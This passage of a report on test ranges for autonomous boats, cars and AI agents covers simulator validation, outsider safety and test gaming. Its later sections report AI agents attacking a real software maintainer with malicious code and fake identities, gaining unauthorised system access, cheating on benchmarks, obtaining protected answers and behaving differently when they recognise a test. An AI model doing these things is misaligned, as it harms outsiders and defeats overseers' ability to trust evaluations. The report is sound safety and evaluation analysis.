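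To find the cause, the researchers gave the second program the true positions of the obstacles. It then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, so the failures came from perception. The simulator also made left turns 45% too tight but right turns only 14% too tight, probably because someone had calibrated it on right turns. Any statement of where this simulator can be trusted would have to treat left and right turns separately.

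The eight runs were short, used a toy-sized car, and were too few to estimate a failure rate. Still, they suggest that a range with a limited budget should spend it on realistic sensor data first.

### Mixing real and simulated traffic

Mcity tests a real car among virtual ones, so the tests include the car's real brakes and tyres, and a collision does no damage. But they leave out the sensors, which caused the trouble in the model car.

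A mixed test also needs validation. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) compares one such platform with real driving in five situations, including roundabouts and unprotected left turns, and reports discrepancies "within an acceptable range". Anyone relying on the platform should ask who set that range and whether they set it before seeing the results.

#### Simulated encounters at sea

Simulators are especially useful for ships because a program can search for failures on its own. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022) demonstrates this on a collision-avoidance system for a small, fast vessel. Each requirement becomes a formula that gives a score instead of a pass or fail. For example, if the rule is to stay 150 metres clear, a gap of 170 metres might score +20 and a gap of 140 metres −10. After each run, a statistical model estimates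 the scores of encounters not yet simulated and the uncertainty of each estimate. The program then runs an encounter where the estimate is low or very uncertain. It stops when it finds a failure or has covered the whole set of encounters to a chosen level of confidence.

That confidence applies only to the simulated vessel. A real radar can lose track of a motorboat, leading to a collision. If the simulated radar never does, no amount of searching in the simulator will find that collision. The scoring can also be wrong, because someone has to translate the collision regulations into numbers. Vasanthan and colleagues therefore want experienced testers to spot-check individual verdicts.

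A Dutch project tried 11 encounter scenarios in a simulator and then recreated them in the North Sea with a 26-metre crew boat and two other vessels, according to Baird Maritime's *Joint Industry Project Autonomous Shipping conducts first sea trials*. This gives the paired simulated and real results that validation needs, except for near-collisions, which a responsible crew will break off.

In *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels*, Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel (2025) had a real boat meet a simulated ship. The boat carried a market-ready steering product with collision avoidance. An onboard computer supplied the simulated ship's radar tracks and identification signals, and moved the boat's digital twin to match the real boat's position. The twin's position was off by 34 centimetres on average, and by less than 2.4 metres 95% of the time, with a delay of about a quarter of a second.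 Errors that small hardly matter when testing whether a boat passes another ship at a safe distance.

The two vessels met head-on, so the boat should have made a clear turn to the right. Instead, the product started to turn away, returned to its route too soon, had to avoid the ship again and steered the boat in a full circle. When the simulated ship also took avoiding action, as the rules require, the boat made two full circles. A launch crew told to hold a straight course would not have exposed this second problem. The test didn't cover the radar, because the product received ready-made tracks. A few runs can't establish a failure rate, but they are enough to refute a claim that the product follows the rules. Although the other ship was simulated, the boat was real, and the researchers had to cut one run short before it hit part of the harbour.

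#### Correcting the simulator with measurements

The ground truth that NPL collects at Plymouth could make simulated sensors more realistic. Suppose the workboat's simulated radar detects a small launch at 1,500 metres, but measurements in choppy water show that the real radar detects it at 900. In the right-angle crossing, each vessel travels at 5 metres a second, so the gap between them closes at about 7 metres a second. At the measured distance, the software would have 57 seconds between detecting the launch and reaching the 500-metre mark, instead of 141. Some simulated passes would become failures once the staff entered the measured distance.

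The staff should check the corrected simulator against measurements from days they didn't use to correct it, since it will match the other days anyway.

### Simulated users and mock services

For an AI agent, the simulated customer is the part most likely to be wrong, and the matching physical test is a conversation with a person. In a study of τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues varied the customer while keeping the agent and tasks the same. Three groups of people role-played the customers, which showed how much people differ. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human customers, people scored 92.7 and the best of the 31 simulators scored 76.0.

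The agent did better with most of the general-purpose models than with people, so the simulations mostly gave false confidence. The simulated customers volunteered more details and seldom got annoyed, which made the agent's job easier. More capable models weren't consistently more realistic. In a small trial on 50 tasks, telling a model how people behave made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

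Zhou and colleagues also compared the benchmark's automatic verdicts with the customers' judgments. Customers thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the checking program marked as failures, and they were at least partly dissatisfied with 33% of those it passed. The customers aren't necessarily right, since someone can leave happy without knowing that the agent booked the wrong flight. A range should report both verdicts because they measure different things.

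*Lost in Simulation* found that simulated scores were too low on some tasks and too high on others. Its researchers picked 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and recruited about 40 people for most of their groups. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with them. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each. An agent that succeeds at a task 30% of the time will fail five runs in a row about one time in six. Even so, a range can't correct simulated scores by subtracting a fixed number of points.

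The choice of simulator also affects the score. With the same agent and the same 115 tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A seller could gain about nine points just by switching simulators, so the range should choose the simulator and name it in the report.

For the purchasing agent, the staff could take 200 requests, have a simulated employee and a real one make each of them, and fill in the same two-by-two table as for the workboat. Again, they should include plenty of requests that went well in simulation.

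Mock services are easier to check than mock people, because a real service usually answers the same request in the same way. Range staff can record a few hundred exchanges between a firm and its suppliers' systems, replay the requests to the mock versions, and compare the replies, error messages and delays. If the real payment system takes 40 seconds to reply at the end of the month and the mock one always takes one second, an agent that gives up after 30 seconds will pass its test on the range but fail when the firm uses it.

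## Protecting outsiders during a test

Unlike a mistake in a simulator, a mistake on the water can injure somebody who never agreed to take part. The simplest protection is to close the range. The harbour town could hold its trials in a marked area on weekday mornings, with a guard boat to turn yachts away. Like restricted airspace for drones, a closed range rules out real encounters, such as one with a dinghy that changes course without warning. An open range allows these encounters but puts the people in the dinghies at risk.

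How open a range can safely be depends on how quickly its staff can stop the machine. Suppose the workboat develops a fault and heads for the edge of its closed area at 5 metres a second. If the staff need 10 seconds to notice and 15 to decide, and the stop command takes 5 seconds to work, the boat covers 150 metres and might drift another 40 before it stops. The town therefore needs at least 190 metres of empty water inside the boundary, and more if the tide runs outwards. In open water nobody can guarantee that margin, so the staff have to reduce the speed, shorten the delay or put somebody on board.

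### Permission to test in the air, at sea and on the road

In the United States, a drone operator can ask the FAA to waive a standard rule, such as the requirement to keep the drone in sight. The applicant has to describe the flight and explain how the crew will keep other people safe, including, for example, how the crew will detect a helicopter and what the drone will do if it loses its radio link. A test range is a useful place to collect evidence for the application. If the FAA grants the waiver, it attaches written conditions. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a rule that would replace many of the waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight.

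The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, issued interim guidelines on trials of autonomous ships in June 2019. Under the guidelines, a trial should be at least as safe as the IMO's existing rules require. The organisers should reduce the risks as far as reasonably practicable, use qualified operators on board or ashore, guard against hacking, and inform outsiders whom the trial could affect. They may need permission from the country whose flag the ship flies and the country whose waters it uses. The guidelines aren't binding by themselves, so outsiders' protection depends on those two countries.

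The IMO has also been writing a code for autonomous cargo ships in regular service. It planned to adopt a voluntary version in May 2026, then gather experience with it before a mandatory version takes effect in January 2032. So in 2026 no international code for autonomous ships is compulsory. Under the IMO's plan, a human master remains responsible for each ship but may be ashore. A small workboat would instead come under national rules, such as Britain's Workboat Code, which has had an annex on remotely operated vessels since December 2023.

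Road trials have often combined a permit with a safety driver, a trained person who takes over when the software makes a mistake. California's 2014 rules required both, along with $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover and a report within ten days of any collision. Britain's code of practice doesn't require a special permit if a driver or operator, inside the vehicle or elsewhere, is ready to take control. Both arrangements depend on that person paying attention when they need to take over.

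### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, concluded in November 2019 that a mobile phone had distracted the car's safety driver throughout the trip. The driver looked back at the road about a second before the impact.

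The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 19 metres a second, so she was then over 100 metres away, and hard braking could have stopped the car in about 30 metres. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time discarded the record of her earlier movement. Its design did not account for pedestrians outside a crossing. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but did not respond for another second, because Uber's engineers had added a delay to prevent braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the test software was driving.

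These design choices left more for the safety driver to catch. Yet Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and its managers rarely checked recordings from the driver-facing camera. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. Among the contributing factors, it cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision and failure to deal with complacency, as well as Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired. It recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators before they test.

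People monitoring a test become more complacent as the software improves. If a car needs its safety driver to intervene once every 5,000 miles and averages 25 miles an hour, the driver goes 200 hours between interventions. A range that relies on a human monitor therefore has to check that the monitor is paying attention, and needs a second safeguard that works even when the monitor isn't.

The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

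### AISI's July 2026 incident

In a July 2026 cybersecurity test, AISI asked AI agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards their developers use in public versions.

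Staff ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic regards the behaviour as severe.

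AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. The activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. A system designed to watch the runs live might have caught the problem days earlier, but they had none.

No agent broke out of the isolated machine it was running on. The isolation protected AISI's other systems, but it did not protect outsiders, because the agents could already reach them through the open internet connection.

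Some of the causes were ordinary mistakes. In several runs, faulty instructions made the task look unsolvable to the agent within its limits. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. Better instructions might not have been enough, though, since the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

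One agent left messages and accounts on a public website, and later agents found and used them. AISI could reset its simulated network between runs, but not the internet. The runs were therefore not independent, which makes nine in 43 an unreliable estimate of how often a fresh run would go wrong.

### The replays and the newer models

AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident from just before the agent submitted the code. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far, and the researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of the agent's actions, so the replays couldn't hurt anyone.

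After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. An explicit prohibition is therefore well worth writing, but with so few samples the true failure rate could be from about 3% to 31%. The prohibition was in the summary, and a model might give more weight to one in its main instructions.

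Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where they had called the attack harmful when questioned. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models. With either wording, range operators can't clear an agent for open testing by asking it what it would do.

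Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. For instance, the model took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because the researchers had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

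To find out whether the incident was a one-off, they also built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
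| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The models' reasons for acting as they did matter as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone further. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also suspected more often that their behaviour was being tested, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement would last outside a test. OpenAI's rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, but Astra's figure is also hard to interpret because the model concluded in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

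### Why an agent's escape is harder to notice

A workboat that leaves its area appears on the range's radar and is visible to anyone nearby, but a stranger who gets a message from an agent's ordinary-looking account may never learn that a test was under way. The message can arrive in under a second. At one message a minute, an agent could send more than 4,000 in the three days before an alert like AISI's.

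The delay can be much longer. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then screened about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

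Stopping an agent is also less effective than towing a boat home, because shutting down the agent doesn't withdraw the messages it has sent. AISI had to work with GitHub, the website that hosts the software project, to remove what the agent had left there.

Tests of AI agents also have no general equivalent of a drone waiver. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American government's framework for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary. For now, most of the protection for outsiders has to come from the range's own rules.

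### Opening a range in stages

A range for AI agents could open in three stages, much as Altitude Angel planned to remove one protection at a time from its drone flights.

1. **Sealed.** The agent uses mock services and copies of websites, with no route out. Before each series of runs, a technician tries to reach the internet from the agent's machine, and the runs go ahead only if every attempt fails. The staff also put invented bystanders in the simulation, such as a supplier with no part in the task, and count how often the agent acts against them.
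2. **Limited.** The agent can read a list of approved websites and contact people who have agreed to take part. A program that the agent can't alter holds everything it sends until a member of staff approves it.
3. **Open.** The agent can deal with strangers, within limits on messages, new accounts and spending. A monitoring program checks each action against the task and blocks those outside it. Each of the agent's accounts names the range and gives a telephone number.

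The approval step gives staff a margin for error, as empty water does around a boat. If a purchasing agent makes 2,000 requests an hour and 10 of them would affect someone outside the range, one person has six minutes to check each of those 10. If 500 would, the approver will soon be approving requests without reading them, and staff should slow the agent down or keep it sealed off from the outside.

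Staff should decide beforehand how many clean runs an agent needs before it moves up a stage. Even 300 clean runs in the sealed stage, enough to support a failure rate below 1%, wouldn't show that the agent behaves as well when it thinks nobody is testing it. The next stage's controls must therefore be able to contain an agent that misbehaves, and AISI (2026) now sets the same requirement for its own test environments. An agent that gets a new model, tool or permission should return to the sealed stage.

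#### A named person who can stop the run

Each run needs one named person on duty who can stop it without asking anyone, and whose job doesn't depend on finishing the tests. The stop should work from outside the agent, by cutting its network connection and cancelling its passwords, because a message asking the agent to stop works only if the agent obeys. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends rehearsing emergency shutdowns and using short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

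The Tempe crash is a reason not to make the person supervising a test watch a scrolling log for eight hours. The monitoring program should raise the alarm, and the person should decide how to respond. Once a week, staff could insert a fake violation without warning and time the response. If the person takes ten minutes to stop an agent that may send one message a minute, ten messages could get out, and the range should account for that when setting its limits.

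#### Telling the people affected

AISI informed GitHub, and together they notified the users whom the agent had contacted. It published its report on 4 August, a week after the alert. A range could turn this into a rule before its first open run:

- The staff tell anyone whom the agent deceived, attacked or contacted without permission within 24 hours of identifying them, even if no harm is apparent.
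- The notice explains what the agent did, what the person should check and whom to call.
- The range publishes an account within 30 days, leaving out names and any weakness that somebody still has to fix.
- The staff keep full logs for at least two years, so that they can search them again when they learn of a new kind of failure.

The 24 hours start when the staff identify the person, so how well the rule works depends on the monitoring. Under it, the people affected by Anthropic's January incident would still have waited until August.

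#### Agreeing who pays

If an agent damages an outsider's system, the developer and the range can each blame the other, since the developer supplied the model and the range left internet access open. In AISI's incident, the model overstepped and the test set-up allowed it. The Record reports that this and similar incidents have raised questions about liability and disclosure.

A workable agreement would have the range's insurer pay the injured person first, so that they don't have to prove whether the range or the developer was at fault. The range and the developer would settle their shares afterwards. These could depend on what each party controlled, with the range paying more if it misconfigured the network and the developer paying more if it concealed an earlier incident. The agreement should also set a minimum amount of insurance, as California did for cars.

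ARIA's plans for the Scaling Trust Arena cover some of the protection outsiders need. ARIA wants its contractor to propose protections against agents that break out of the site. Its planned Safety Oversight Committee can comment on disclosures and on challenges that could lead to dangerous abilities, but it has no stated power to stop a run. Someone else will need that power from the first day.

ARIA has offered to consider sharing liability for malicious code that runs "within the intended scope" of a challenge. An agent that attacks an unrelated software project is outside that scope, so the contract would need a separate clause to cover the kind of harm that AISI's test nearly caused.

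## Preventing developers and agents from gaming the test

A test can be safe for everyone nearby and still give a false result, because whoever enters it wants to pass. The workboat's builder might rehearse the range's forty crossings until the boat can handle those and little else. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because engineers who keep every change that raises the score will keep some that help only on the test, along with real improvements. Training that rewards high scores has the same effect on a model.

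Gaming takes four main routes, and each leaves different traces in the data.

| Route | Example | How it shows in the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuning to known scenarios | A builder rehearses the forty published crossings | The score falls on new scenarios of equal difficulty |
| Reporting the best of many versions | A seller enters 27 versions of its agent and advertises the top score | The winner's score falls when the range tests it again |
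| Detecting the test | A car cleans its exhaust fully only in the laboratory | Behaviour changes in service, or when staff remove the signs of a test |
| Exploiting the scoring | An agent satisfies the checking program without doing the task | The score disagrees with a full reading of the record |

### Tuning to known scenarios

Suppose the workboat passes 38 of the 40 published crossings but only 29 of 40 new ones. Chance would rarely produce a gap that wide, but the new crossings might be harder. To find out, the staff can test another boat whose builder has seen neither set. If that boat does equally well on both, the workboat's builder has probably tuned the software to the published crossings.

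Language models can learn a test even if nobody tunes them to it, because their training data includes much of the public internet. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects, and the original fixes are online. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model OpenAI probed could recall the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the task description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning drew on the software's release notes. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this benchmark.

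### How Volkswagen's cars detected the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected laboratory emissions tests, according to the violation notice that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in September 2015. In these tests, a car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds, which always takes the same time, without turning the steering wheel. The software identified the test from the steering, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

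For a 2014 study, researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens that passed in the laboratory exceeded the emissions limit on the road, one by 15 to 35 times and the other by 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

The road figures alone didn't prove deception, since hills and hard acceleration raise any engine's emissions. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled some cars. California's regulator then drove part of the standard pattern repeatedly on the rollers, and emissions rose as the test went on. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators held back approval of the next year's models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

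Europe was already working on road tests, and the scandal sped them up. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass a drive of 90 to 120 minutes on public roads with portable equipment on board, as well as a new laboratory test. Traffic, weather and the driver all vary, so software can't match the drive to a fixed pattern. Partly because road measurements are less exact, and partly to give manufacturers time, regulators at first accepted nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and later 1.43 times. Since September 2020, national authorities have also had to check vehicles already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new registrations.

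### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a ranking that AI companies advertise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had tested 10. Companies could publish the score of the version they preferred and withdraw the rest. The paper's later conference version adds that Meta then published one model, which took second place.

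Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each score is the version's true level plus random noise with standard deviation σ. One version has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 2σ above its true level, but the chance that at least one of 27 does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or nearly half. If all 27 are equally good, the best score is on average 2.0σ too high.

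| Versions tested | Average inflation of the best score |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 27 | 2.00σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ |

For a purchasing agent that truly succeeds on 80% of requests, σ over 300 requests is √(0.8 × 0.2/300), or 2.3 percentage points. The best of 27 such versions would score about 85%. The effect on a pass/fail test can be worse. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of requests has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a violation. If its seller enters 27 versions with the same violation rate and independent results, the chance that at least one passes is about 74%.

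Singh, Nan and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both of which its developers had considered for release, scored 1059 and 1097.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap. They do, and a gap of 17 points is about what noise would produce. But a company that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one. LMArena estimates that this inflates scores by about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which, by the table, implies a σ of about 5 points. The margins for the identical copies were roughly 20 points either way. If those are 95% margins, σ was about 10, and the best of 27 copies would have gained about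 20 points.

The study's larger figures are less reliable. In one place it puts the simulated gain at about 100 points from 10 versions, and in another at about 50 points from 20. LMArena objects that the researchers arbitrarily chose the spread of scores in that simulation. It also argues that private tests benefit users by helping companies find their best model. That argument holds for any part of the lead that comes from a better model, and new votes can show how large that part is.

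In response to the study, LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes after release, if the company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. Adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones would leave roughly half the inflation, whereas a score based only on the new votes would have none.

The two sides also dispute who knew about private testing. LMArena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer can submit as many versions as the site has room for. Singh, Nan and colleagues found no private tests by university laboratories. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, but their employer doesn't affect the math of how selection changes scores.

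Private tests also give a company more of the site's questions to train on. In one experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on a related automated benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. LMArena replies that this benchmark uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the gain may not carry over to votes by people. The experiment is still a clear example of tuning to a known test.

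### AI agents that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote code that detected laboratory tests. An AI agent can recognise a test without being programmed to, perhaps because a supplier has an obviously invented name or a forbidden shortcut is too easy to find. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

To measure how well models recognise tests, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 chats and agent runs, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. Because the researchers asked directly, these figures measure how well models recognise tests when prompted,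 not how often they think about tests while working.

Researchers measure models' unprompted awareness of being tested by examining their written reasoning and by using tools that read their internal activity. According to Li and colleagues, in 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, stated awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

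Anthropic's November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2 used a stricter measure, counting only cases where evaluation awareness seems to have shaped a concrete choice. This happened in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The report gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much, as cheema points out.

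#### What awareness does to behaviour

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined how six models, working as agents on long tasks, responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six did worse in tests than in comparable situations in real use, whereas Volkswagen's cars did better when they detected a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and the correct purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a wrong one. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real use.

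Other results differ by model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used one environment, and peralice calls the results tentative. They may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding, since the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with a real flaw.

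A range therefore can't correct for an agent's awareness of being tested by taking a fixed amount off every score. *EvalDetectBench* recommends reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results. Staff could also run part of the test with an added line that states the test's purpose. If the line changes the failure rate much, the result depends on what the agent believes about the test, and staff should say so in their claim. A small change is weaker evidence that the result doesn't depend on this belief, because the agent may already have worked out the purpose. In AISI's replays of its July 2026 incident, the newer models behaved better and also suspected a test more often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give any assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

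### Flawed scoring

A scoring program can pass bad work or fail good work, and both errors help people game the test. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for false passes in 2,385 records of runs on 15 agent benchmarks. It counted a score as misleading only if the test exposed a shortcut, the agent used it and the scoring rewarded the result. On the two benchmarks it highlights, it found evidence of shortcuts in about two-thirds of the runs or tasks. Where scores with and without the shortcut could be compared, the shortcut had added between 0.45 and 1.00, which can be the difference between failure and full marks. Those comparisons cover only cases with a known shortcut, so they don't show how inflated a typical score is.

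An agent can use a shortcut without breaking a rule, for instance by looking up a published answer when the instructions allow searching. In a few runs that look more deliberate, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the public benchmark it was being tested on and obtained the protected answers, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026).

AI models often try to cheat on tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they called their own cheating wrong less than half the time. In 2025 CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, also found many attempts to cheat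 on its benchmarks, though few succeeded.

Tests can also wrongly fail an agent, though this is less obviously connected with gaming. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In most of these cases, the agent had done the task in a way the checking program didn't accept, and in the rest, the task was broken. The error rate ranged from none of 24 runs on one benchmark to more than a fifth on two others.

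OpenAI reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that demanded a detail the instructions never gave. These flaws reward exposure to the test, because an agent can pass such a problem if it has seen the original fix but fails otherwise. Three engineers had reviewed every problem before the benchmark was released. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) concludes that a single review isn't enough for a benchmark's whole life.

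Reading the records catches many of these errors, but it is slow. If 1% of 2,000 runs involve cheating, someone who reads 50 at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none of it. Reading all 2,000 at 20 minutes each would take 667 hours. CAISI suggests having an AI program screen every record. People would then check the records it flags. The range could also have them read the record of every run that decides a pass, and a random sample of the rest. Staff should plant known cases of cheating among the records to find out how many the program misses.

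### What each remedy costs

#### Held-out and varied scenarios

A held-out scenario is one that the range keeps secret from developers until it is used, as NIST does with its test data. This is easy with a boat, because it meets the launch without receiving a file that describes the encounter. When an agent runs on its developer's computers, the developer can record every request, so the range has to treat a scenario as public after one use. If each purchasing request costs £150 to write and check, a new set of 300 costs £45,000 per test. The range could reuse its scenarios if it ran the agent on its own sealed machines, but many developers won't hand over their models.

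The range could replace its scenarios gradually, perhaps a third each quarter, and use the remaining two-thirds to compare new results with earlier ones. ARIA plans to review the Scaling Trust Arena every quarter and may add or retire challenges, which could have a similar effect. Scores on the older scenarios become less trustworthy with each use, so the range should report them separately from scores on the new ones.

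Random variation is cheaper. For the workboat, a program could draw the launch's speed, angle and starting time from published ranges on the morning of the test. California's regulator exposed weak pollution controls with an even simpler change, by repeating part of a known pattern. But a boat that has learned to handle every angle of one crossing may still fail when two vessels approach at once. Results are also harder to compare when one boat may get an easier draw than another. Using the same draw for every boat tested in a given month solves this, as long as builders can't tell each other what to expect.

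None of this hides the fact that a test is going on. Builders of agent tests can use real firms' records, ordinary spelling mistakes and dull tasks to make a mock company less obviously fake. This takes work, and a later model may notice something that today's models miss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes another approach, in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. They had trained that model to behave differently in tests. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which few outside ranges have.

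#### Limits on submissions and publication of every attempt

Singh, Nan and colleagues recommend publicly limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time, and permanently publishing every score. A limit of three versions in total would still leave scores inflated by 0.85σ, more than two-fifths of the inflation from 27 versions. It could also stop an honest firm from returning with a repaired product. The range could allow unlimited development runs on one set of scenarios and two attempts a year on another set, with only the second set counting as evidence. It would have to count attempts by owner, or a firm could gain extra attempts by entering through its subsidiaries.

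Publishing every attempt lets readers judge how much selection occurred, but it may drive customers away. LMArena publishes results only for models that are available to the public. A milder rule would require publishing how many versions a firm entered and the spread of their scores, without naming the versions it dropped. The most reliable correction is to let the firm choose its best version, then test that version once more on new scenarios and ignore the earlier scores. This requires one extra test and removes the inflation caused by selection, provided that the firm can't repeat the final test until it gets a score it likes.

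#### Independent operation and a matching version

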